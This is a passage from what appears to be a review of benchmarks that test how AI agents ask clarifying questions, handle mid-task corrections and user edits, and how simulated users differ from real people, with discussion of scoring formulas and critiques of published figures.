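Sonnet 5 made 178 more requests and completed 19 more tasks, or about nine more requests for each additional success. Its performance on details it could infer didn't change, so the gain almost certainly came from the answers it received. An Ask-F1 computed from these figures would rise from 36% to 57%, but needless requests grew nearly sevenfold, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much Jordan minds being asked.

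Agents given more of the history asked fewer needless questions, but Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 34% with no history to 21% with all of it. The extra history apparently made the model more likely to act on an assumption instead of asking.

A language model, Sonnet 5, produced the judgments behind these scores by splitting the agents' messages into separate requests and matching each to a missing detail. On 100 attempts that people had also labelled, it agreed with them on 95.2% of the judgments for recall (κ = 0.90) and 93.9% of those for precision (κ = 0.82), where κ allows for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. For overall task success, agreement was 97.0%. Sonnet 5 also played the user and was one of the agents under test, so it might have favoured its own attempts, but Gemini 3.7 Flash gave consistent results as a second judge. Ning and colleagues also checked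 the simulated user's replies to four of the agents and found that 96.6% were accurate and volunteered nothing extra.

### Several questions in one message

Suppose an agent sends Jordan one message that asks for both the time and the size of the party. iPrefBench counts two requests and credits both. HiL-Bench's tool matches the message to at most one gap, so the agent gets one answer and must notice that the other is missing. A person would normally answer both. GPT-5.2 bundled its questions in nearly every LHAW attempt in which it asked anything, so HiL-Bench's rule could considerably lower an agent's recall because of a harmless habit.

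Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, favour bundling. They removed or blurred information in 750 programming problems, three ways each, and measured how soon agents recovered it from a rule-based user. Their efficiency-adjusted recall gives less credit for later answers:

EAR = (1 ÷ number of missing facts) × sum over recovered facts of 1 ÷ log₂(turn + 1)

A fact recovered in the first turn scores 1, in the second about 0.63, and in the third 0.5. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered 64% of the missing facts, but Qwen2.5-Coder took an average of 2.4 turns to get each one and Qwen3-Coder took 1.6. Their EARs were 0.37 and 0.46, respectively. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about one thing and identify other missing information only after the reply. GPT-5-Coder, which usually put all its questions into one structured message, had the highest EAR, 0.72. The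 published scores appear to apply the discount for later turns to each agent's average turn, which would make them slightly too low for agents whose timing varied.

EAR penalizes delay but not needless questions. An agent could ask fifty questions in its first message, recover every fact and get a perfect score, even though the user would have to read all fifty.

### Whether extra questions should count against an agent

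The main score in AppWorld-UL requires an agent to complete the task and ask every listed question. Chen and colleagues left precision out of this score because, they argue, everyday tasks often have several good solutions, so no list can include every reasonable question. Most of their single-problem tasks list only one question, so an agent that asked it and one other sensible question would have a precision of 50%.

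HiL-Bench is open to the same objection. Its seven criteria ensure that every listed gap matters, but they also exclude some questions worth asking. For example, port 8080 can't be a gap because it is easy to guess, so a careful agent that checks before using it is told "irrelevant question" and loses precision.

Whether a question is needless can also depend on which agent asks it. In Ambig-SWE, agents could ask the user which files to edit, although the code contained the answer. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of the issues where it got this information and 5% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% and 55%, respectively, and often searched the code again after the user had told it where to look. The issues in each group may have differed in difficulty, but a weak agent may need to ask a question that would waste the user's time if a strong agent asked it.

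A score that leaves out precision gives an agent no reason to stop asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that the burden on the user grows when several agents share one person. If two coding agents have both paused for an answer, a needless question from one delays the other. The right moment for an agent to interrupt then depends on the person's availability and the other agents' needs, which are not part of its own task.

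Agents ask many questions they have no obvious need to ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different personas, the agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with the task's requirements. Some of the 53% may have been requests for confirmation, which can be useful before an action the agent can't undo. But asking can also do harm if the simulated user improvises an answer that contradicts the task. This happened in 9% of the answers, and attempts with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest.

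Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that precision is related to task success. Agents that wrote code had a precision of 80% to 91% on the tasks they completed and 40% to 47% on those they failed. This doesn't show that the extra questions caused the failures, since an agent that is already struggling may ask more. *PersonaCUABench* supports this reading, since agents asked more often on tasks that they also failed when given the request in its original wording.

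The case for precision is strongest in tests like iPrefBench, where the designers can point to where in the history the agent should have found the answer. When a question counts as needless only because nobody put it on a list, Chen and colleagues' choice to report precision separately seems fairer. A developer can then see that an agent asks a lot without treating every unexpected question as a mistake.

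A score can also penalize questions directly. LHAW's gain per question does this in a simple way, while *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) adds up a penalty for the whole conversation, along with penalties for poor questions. It also reports how often the agent asked something too vague or too broad to match a supported question, and how often the test forced a final answer because the agent kept asking questions. For now, the conversation penalty is based mostly on the number of tokens the agent uses, so a short question that interrupts someone in a meeting is penalized less than a long one that they can answer at a glance.

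## Corrections sent after the agent has started work

To test how an agent handles a correction, a benchmark has to send a message the agent didn't ask for, and the timing affects how hard the message is to act on. If the message always arrives after six actions, an agent on a 10-action task is more than halfway through, while an agent on a 25-action task may still be looking for the right page.

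In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead time the user's message as a share of the agent's own run. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, appeared in April 2026 and uses 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, in which an agent operates copies of five kinds of website, including a forum, a map and an online shop. The agent first carries out the user's initial request from start to finish. A program counts the actions, replays the run up to 60% of that number, inserts the user's message and lets the agent continue. The message arrives after action 6 of a 10-action run, for example, and after action 15 of a 25-action run.

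Sending the correction at a fixed percentage of each run makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that the agents are equally committed to a course of action when it arrives. At 60%, one agent may have only read pages while another has already submitted a form.

### Additions, revisions and retractions

InterruptBench has three kinds of message. An addition supplies a detail that the first request left out. In one task, the user asks to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, a Pittsburgh attraction. A revision corrects a mistake, for example, if the user first named the wrong university. A retraction removes a condition, for example, if the user asked for a route without tolls and then said tolls were fine.

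Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the initial requests and the messages under three rules:

- The request and the message together must mean the same as the original task and have the same answer.
- Without the message, the answer must be different.
- The message must sound like something a real user would write.

The first rule lets Zou and colleagues reuse WebArena-Lite's answers and scoring programs. The second should stop an agent from succeeding if it ignores the message. Zou and colleagues read every message to check that it was necessary, but many of the retractions apparently weren't, because Opus 4.5 completed 30% of the retraction tasks without receiving the message.

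### Success within k actions

To measure how quickly an agent adapts, Zou and colleagues count the actions it takes after the message:

SR(k) = (1 / N) × Σ I[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions between the message and success on task i. I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If three of four runs succeed after 3, 8 and 20 further actions and the fourth never succeeds, SR(10) is 50% and SR(30) is 75%.

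On additions, Opus 4.5 reached a success rate of about 50% within ten actions (k = 10) and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40% and 44%, and the other four models ended between 23% and 38%. Most of the successes came within ten actions, partly because the agents had already completed 60% of a run before the count began. Newer models had replaced all six by December 2026.

Each interrupted run also has a matching run in which the message never arrives, scored against what the user finally wanted. Every task therefore has one of four paired outcomes. The counts for Opus 4.5 were:

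| Message | Both runs succeed | Only with the message | Only without it | Both fail | Success without message | Success with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 21 | 70 | 1 | 73 | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 3 | 86 | 1 | 75 | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 44 | 41 | 6 | 74 | 30% | 52% |

The captions of the appendix tables for revisions and retractions swap the two mixed outcomes. Taken as written, they would mean that revisions caused 86 tasks to fail, which the published success curves rule out.

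Revisions give the clearest evidence that an agent used the correction. Without the correction, Opus 4.5 carried out the mistaken request and almost never reached the right answer, so nearly all its successes depended on it.

The remaining failures are harder to interpret because Zou and colleagues didn't include runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start. The results therefore don't show how many failures the interruption caused. For each kind of message, both runs failed on 73 to 75 tasks, which suggests that many of these tasks were too hard for Opus 4.5.

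Pairing outcomes also lets us compare effort without mixing successful and failed runs. Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 generated about 1,700 more tokens per task, compared with 138 more for Opus 4.5. Haiku's increase was largest, at about 2,600 tokens, on tasks it failed both with and without the message.

### When earlier progress remains valid

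InterruptBench mainly tests whether an agent takes in new information. Zou and colleagues describe its interruptions as messages that "do not invalidate progress already made". In the map task, the agent learns about Randyland after it has calculated a route from the wrong starting point. It then has to change the "From" field and calculate again, but in the failed run it reported times for the old route. The agent failed to update, but the mistake can be fixed with one edit, and nobody has received a wrong email or parcel.

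Opus 4.5 showed no sign that having done more work made additions harder to handle. It succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through the run and 57% when it came at 80%. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42% between the same two points, a difference of eight tasks.

Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models cope worse with late messages, but some of their figures appear to be copying errors. Haiku's scores at 40%, 60% and 80% of the run are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's on every website. One of these scores, 28% at the standard 60% position, also conflicts with the main results, where Haiku scores 38%.

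Sending more messages raised success in InterruptBench. In a separate test with up to three messages, Opus 4.5's score rose from 5% with no messages to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied something the task required, so the rise shows the value of that information and doesn't show that agents cope well with frequent interruptions. DeepSeek's score fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third message, a difference of only one task, which Zou and colleagues treat as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

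An agent can also take in the new instruction but keep following the old one. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by turning tasks with automatic graders into conversations in which the user replaces or withdraws parts of the request. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more abandoned information. On another set of tasks, the average rose from 0.367 to 0.467 when the system had to list, before answering, the requirements that still applied. In these tests, the user changes their mind before the agent acts, so the agent never has to undo work it has already done.

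### How late information loses its value

Gulati and colleagues measured how much it helps to give an agent a missing fact at different times. They ran each of their 84 LHAW variants under seven conditions, in which the agent received the full instruction, no extra information, or the missing fact at one of five points during the work. With three attempts per condition and up to four models, this came to 6,048 runs. They call the messages clarifications, although the agent could not ask for them.

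The timing depends on a reference run with the full instruction. If B is the average number of actions in three such runs, rounded to a whole number, and f is the chosen share of the run, then:

injection action = max(1, ⌊B × f⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down. If the reference runs take 18, 20 and 22 actions, B is 20. At f = 0.3 the message arrives after action 6, and at f = 0.9 after action 18. Each model has its own B for each task. Time an agent wastes because of the missing fact doesn't move the injection point.

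Rounding matters on short tasks. On MCP-Atlas, B ranged from 6 to 20, so "10%" nearly always meant after the first action. For a six-action task, 10% and 30% fall at the same point. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks had a B of 1, so all five messages came after the same action.

Gulati and colleagues also propose a limit on what late information can achieve:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the improvement from learning the fact at time t, V(0) is the improvement from knowing it at the start, and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on it. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start raised pass@3 from 0.40 to 0.80, so V(0) is 0.40. If half the actions so far depended on the goal, a message stating the goal at that point could add at most 0.20, for a score of 0.60.

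The limit assumes that an agent can't undo its actions, but an agent that has saved a file in the wrong format can often save it again. Taken literally, the formula also makes late information worthless if the first action depended on the missing fact, even if the rest of the task remains. Gulati and colleagues didn't measure C(t) directly, so the formula works better as an explanation of why some facts might be urgent than as a proven bound.

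The table gives pass@3 for the main results, from May 2026.

| Benchmark | Missing fact | Full instruction | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| | Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
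| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| | Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| | Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after one action was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% of the way through the reference run, learning it no longer helped. In one task, the user asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis" and meant CSV, but agents used JSON unless told otherwise. When the correction came at 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. The sample is small, though. The fall in success rate from 0.78 to 0.39 represents a drop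 from 14 successes to 7 among 18 task-model pairs.

The results don't support the abstract's claim that any kind of information that arrives after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never arrived. On SWE-Bench Pro, a constraint that arrived 90% of the way through still raised pass@3 from 0.56 to 0.68, and a goal raised it from 0.46 to 0.71. The best evidence for the claim is input information on MCP-Atlas, where the score was 0.25 when the message arrived at 90% and 0.33 with no message, but that is a difference of about two successes in 28. The body of the paper also rejects the claim for constraints.

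Late information may keep more of its value on SWE-Bench Pro because an agent can rewrite its code at any time before the tests run. A separate message may also be easier to notice than the same facts in a long instruction. Agents scored 1.00 when they learned the missing input 10% of the way through, compared with 0.83 when the full instruction included it, although Gulati and colleagues attribute such reversals mainly to chance.

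### Wasted work and the timing of questions

Late information can waste an agent's effort even when the agent succeeds. Gulati and colleagues count an action taken before the message as wasted if it doesn't appear in the reference run. On TheAgentCompany, the share of wasted actions rose from 0% when the message arrived 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it arrived 90% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

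On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. The high starting figure is a reason for caution about the measure, since most of these agents had taken only one action by then, and agents may begin the same task in different ways for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. Useful exploration also counts as waste. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may list all the tables first, a step the fully informed agent can skip.

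In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents could decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions weren't entirely spontaneous, because the prompt gave agents the same strong hint to ask that LHAW used.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. But the evidence for asking about goals early comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where early goal information made no clear difference. By their own analysis, GPT-5.2's average timing was also early enough for questions about inputs. It still succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5, so better timing alone would probably not have made many more of them succeed.

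### Several rounds of feedback

A user can also wait for a finished result and send it back with comments. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this kind, reduced programming problems to one sentence each and gave ten models up to five attempts. A simulated user with access to the full problem and a correct solution responded to each attempt with a sentence, a paragraph, code suggestions or a reworded version of the question.

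On problems from LiveCodeBench, models passed 70% of test cases on average when they had the full problem. With a short version of the problem, they passed 66% when given a paragraph of feedback, 27% when they criticised their own work and 18% when given a reworded question. Some models moved by four places in the ranking. In each round the model writes a new version of a short program, so it never has to undo lasting harm from a bad attempt.

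*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole websites. The agent receives a vague request, such as one for a shop with a product list, a cart and user accounts. A second agent tries out the site in a browser, and a language model turns the failed checks into feedback. In June 2026, GPT-5.4 passed 57% of the checks, weighted by difficulty, in the first round, 82% after one round of feedback and 90% after two. It still completed only 52% of the 50 projects, because a project counts as complete only if every check passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 50 in eight rounds.

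In Asuka-Bench, the quality of an agent's first draft didn't predict well how it would use feedback. Kimi K2.6 rose from 44% to 87% and ranked second to GPT-5.4 in the final round among the models run with the same software. But the feedback combines requirements the user never mentioned with reports of ordinary bugs, so the scores don't separate an agent's ability to take in new requirements from its ability to repair its own mistakes.

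*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new requirements from failure reports. In a drawing program, for example, the user might first send a new requirement that connectors follow a shape as it moves. If a connector then stays behind, the user sends a failure report. The paper's benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 such tasks, and the agent keeps working on the same code throughout.

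In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 59% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start, 69% when they came in stages and 72% when the user also reported failures. With the failure reports, it completed only two more tasks than with staged requirements alone. Across 12 models, the averages were 40%, 52% and 64%.

Agents were much better at following new requests than at making complete repairs. On the first attempt, they implemented 77% of the requirements that depended on new information. Only 15% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within two failure reports. Agents often fixed one problem but left another, and 11% of requirements that had been working failed a later check. FeatureLoop requires agents to repair their own work, but the user never withdraws a requirement, so agents don't have to remove a feature that was right when they built it.

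*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to undo their own work, although the effects of that work stay within the workspace. Each of its 26 coding tasks has 5 to 15 rounds, including at least one correction and one request that conflicts with an earlier one. The agent must rework code it wrote while keeping the rest intact, and after every round, tests check all the requirements that still apply. Among the early rounds, agents passed 43% of those that extended the program, 32% of those with a correction and 25% of those with a conflicting request.

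EvoCode-Bench stops at the first failed round and scores every later round zero. Shen and colleagues state that this "deliberately does not measure recovery". The benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out a correction on the first attempt, but not whether it can repair the result if it gets the correction wrong.

They also compare these scores with a test in which each round starts from correct code. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 77% of rounds in that test but scored 54% when it had to build on its own code, even with the best of four attempts counted for each round. Shen and colleagues attribute most of the gap to problems that accumulate in the agent's code. However, stopping at the first failure could produce a gap this large by itself. An agent that can pass 77% of rounds, and fails the same ones on every attempt, would average about 37% over eight rounds if testing stopped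 at the first failure.

### Users who edit the code themselves

A developer working alongside an agent may change a file instead of sending a message. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when such a change is wrong. A language model prepares a small edit that looks plausible but conflicts with the bug fix the agent has to make. A check confirms that the edit doesn't fix the bug, and that adding it to a correct fix makes the tests fail.

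On their main set of 200 tasks, Tan and colleagues send the edit, along with a message from the user, when the agent first reads or changes the relevant code. The program tries to apply the edit up to three times. On longer tasks, where an agent might never reach that code, they send edits at 25%, 50% and 75% of the length of the model's uninterrupted run.

The conflicting edits lowered the success rate of nine models by 7.7 points on average in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. Interruption alone doesn't explain the losses, because in the seven models that Tan and colleagues also tested with harmless edits, those lowered success by 0.1 points on average, compared with 7.2 for the conflicting ones.

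In 63% of the failures that SWE-Touch examined, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. Opus 4.8 usually changed it, but often replaced it with another wrong version. The task therefore requires the agent to undo the user's mistake rather than its own.

This makes the right response less obvious than in the other tests. The agent has to follow the original bug report and undo the user's latest edit. A real developer who edits the code might have changed their mind about what it should do, and a careful agent would point out the conflict before reversing the edit. The score depends only on the final tests, so an agent gets no credit for pointing out the conflict.

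### Changing a request by voice

People can interrupt a voice agent while it is working or speaking. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) times these interruptions by the state of the agent's tools. The user makes five requests, whose tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds to run. While some of the tools are still running, the user asks to hear one result first, withdraws a request or adds a sixth. In other conversations, the user interrupts the agent's spoken report when it reaches a chosen piece of information.

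He and colleagues tested five commercial voice agents in November 2026. When the user changed nothing, the agents reported every required result in 80% of conversations on average. This fell to 74% when the user withdrew a request, 68% when the user changed priorities and 59% when the user added a request, although an addition also gave the agents one more result to report. Agents often handled the change but left out results requested earlier. Gemini 3.8 Live reported the added result every time, but reported all six results in only half the conversations.

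The headline finding is that even the best agent, GPT Realtime 1.5, completed only 55% of cases after a change. It completed 75% to 80% for each kind of change. The 55% figure is lower apparently because it requires success with all three versions of the same scenario.

When a user withdraws a request in Joi-Bench-Task, the agent only has to leave the unwanted result out of its report. The tools are imitations, so there is no real action to reverse. Even so, GPT Live 1.0 left the result out in only 40% of cases, while the other four agents did so in at least 85%.

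Agents also often failed to finish their report when the user interrupted it. After the user asked for a pause, agents resumed the report in 74% of conversations on average. After a follow-up question, they always answered it but returned to the report in only 49% of conversations, so the user can miss the rest of the results.

### Corrections that contradict completed actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) has the clearest test of whether an agent can reverse its own actions after a correction. In its benchmark, StreamBench, an agent plans an event, arranges travel or publishes a report in 12 to 15 steps. The user's correction always contradicts something the agent has already done. Each tool has a label for how far its effects can be reversed, and versions of the tasks range from fully reversible to 25% reversible.

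A judge model rates the outcome from 1 to 5. It compares the agent's account of what it did with the actual effects, such as the text of emails, the bookings and the amounts paid. The benchmark also counts the earlier actions the agent had to discard. This measures waste more directly than Gulati and colleagues' method, which can count an action as wasted merely because another run went differently.

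StreamBench has only three scenarios, and its tools are simulated. Most of its published runs (29,310) used a predictable program instead of a language model. The main experiment with a real model had 1,008 runs on DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. *UndoBench* (2026) also tests whether agents can repair changes they have already made, but the problem in its tests is a tool fault, such as a lost confirmation, rather than a user changing their mind.

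## How simulated users differ from people

In every test described so far, a program answers the agent's questions or objects to its mistakes. If people would have answered differently or kept quiet, the agent's score may be a poor guide to how well it recovers with them. Two studies measured this difference on τ-bench by giving people the simulated customer's usual brief and keeping the agent and scoring rule the same.

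### People in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States and used all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people separately played the customer in each task, which produced 495 conversations. Each person read the brief, shown beside a chat window, talked to an agent running GPT-5.2 until they thought the task was over, then filled in a survey about it. Thirty-one language models played the same customers with the same agent.

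A GPT-5 judge rated how well each participant had followed the brief and answered the survey, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. This filter removes people who typed anything just to get paid, but it may also remove some of the confusion that real customers bring. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that one researcher considered good enough.

To compare each model with people, Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customer's messages, such as the share of turns with a "please" or "thanks". They scored each feature by how close the two rates were:

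feature score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate for people. Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness.

The feature scores are averaged within four groups. D1 covers style, such as length and politeness. D2 covers how much the customer discloses and how early, D3 covers uncertainty, questions and pushback, and D4 covers reactions to errors, such as annoyance, accusations and changes of approach. Two further parts don't depend on wording. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. The calibration error, ECE, groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and its success with people. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six:

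USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) ÷ 6

| Customer | D1 style | D2 disclosure | D3 clarification | D4 error reaction | Eval | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
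| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 0.086 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |

The row for people compares the three groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling for the simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among them. A stronger model doesn't necessarily simulate customers better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the 31 simulators was among the leading models of December 2026.

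A simulator can also give a realistic success rate without sounding like a person. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same calibration error as people, but an index of only 61.9. Developers who only want to know how often an agent will succeed might reasonably prefer it to a simulator with a higher index.

### What people wrote

People were much briefer than the simulators. They wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if the customer had it, the order number. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and, when asked which order it was, "I am not sure". GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. It finished in three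 turns, while the participant took eight.

That difference matters for a test of recovery because the participant's short messages left the agent more to find out. Clark and Brennan's account of conversation would predict messages this short.

Some simulated users expressed uncertainty more often than people did, and others less often. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its turns, twice as often as people, while UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, hedged in 3.0%.

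People and simulated users also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent pulled up a flight that didn't match the trip the customer had described. The participant rejected it, gave another booking number, then answered the agent's proposed changes with "No" and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer with the same brief, apologised, asked the agent to help find the right booking, and told it to add three bags to the booking they had just been discussing. The participant's replies left the agent to work out what "wrong" referred to, while GPT-4o gave it a new instruction.

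Similar differences appear outside customer service. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, had 146 people plan trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill with an AI assistant, and compared their 2,124 conversations with 1,856 by simulated users. The simulated users wrote 178 tokens per turn, compared with 37 for people. They gave positive feedback in nearly every conversation and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96%. People gave no feedback in 72% of conversations and only positive feedback in 25%, and they promised to follow the advice in 14%. The two groups had different mixes of tasks and assistants, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

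### Why agents succeeded less often with people

Zhou and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. They describe this as an "easy mode" in which simulated customers volunteer information, put up with mistakes and rarely get annoyed.

Another possible reason is that a participant may overlook a line of the brief, which can make the task fail however well the agent behaves. Real customers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to forget what they came for. Seshadri and colleagues, who ran the other study, read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers, and the agent alone for 24% and 49%, respectively.

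Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the difficulty of acting out a written brief. Zhou and colleagues used a stronger agent and different tasks, so participants may have caused a different share of the failures in their study.

### Differences between groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues also asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four of the 18 tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

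The agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts with US participants. The simulated runs averaged 50%, as they had to given how the researchers chose the tasks. The overall difference is small, but the calibration error also captures differences at each level that cancel out in the average:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

The error measures the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers, weighting each difficulty level by its share of people's attempts. For US participants, it was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks where it never succeeded with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

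Seshadri and colleagues' 45.2% can't be compared with Zhou and colleagues' 63.6%. Zhou's team used GPT-5.2 as the agent, a much newer model than GPT-4o, and ran every task in both domains. Seshadri's team used GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks spread evenly across difficulty, and removed names and personality hints from the briefs.

The results for US participants differed by dialect and age:

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error, Standard | Calibration error, African American Vernacular |
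|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 19 points, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded in 46.2% of attempts in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, with calibration errors of 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

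Dialect may not fully explain the difference. Participants in the first group were White and those in the second were Black, and both groups described their own everyday English, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between the groups. But it does show that a developer who relied on a standard simulation would not learn that the agent served one group worse, because the simulated customer gives one success rate for everyone.

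### An effect of how the tasks were sorted

Part of the calibration error may come from sorting tasks by the results of only five simulated runs. Neither this argument nor the calculation below comes from Seshadri and colleagues' paper.

Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 20% with both people and simulated customers. The agent will fail all five simulated runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The researchers would then label the task 0%, find that the agent succeeds 20% of the time with people, and count a 20-point error, even though the simulated customers were no different from people. Similarly, some tasks labelled 100% would have a true success rate below 100%.

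If the true rates of all the candidate tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the expected true rate of a task with c successes in five runs would be:

(c + 1) ÷ 7

That is 14% for a task labelled 0%, 57% for one labelled 60%, and 86% for one labelled 100%. A perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 found for US participants. The effect would be smaller if most tasks nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

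Sorting doesn't explain everything. It predicts 57% success on the tasks labelled 60%, but people achieved 39.0%. With only three such tasks, this difference could be due to chance. Sorting also can't explain the gap between the two US dialect groups, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

The same problem affects their experiments with prompts. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly, about 11 would probably move even with the original prompt. Researchers could avoid this problem by using one set of runs to sort the tasks and another to measure the simulator's success. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid it because they sort tasks by the agent's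 average success across all 31 simulators.

### Training or prompting a simulator to behave like a person

Language models are trained to be helpful assistants, which may be why they are so polite and forthcoming when they play customers. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on the user's side of the conversation instead. They took about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted, and trained UserLM-8b to write the user's messages and decide when to end the conversation.

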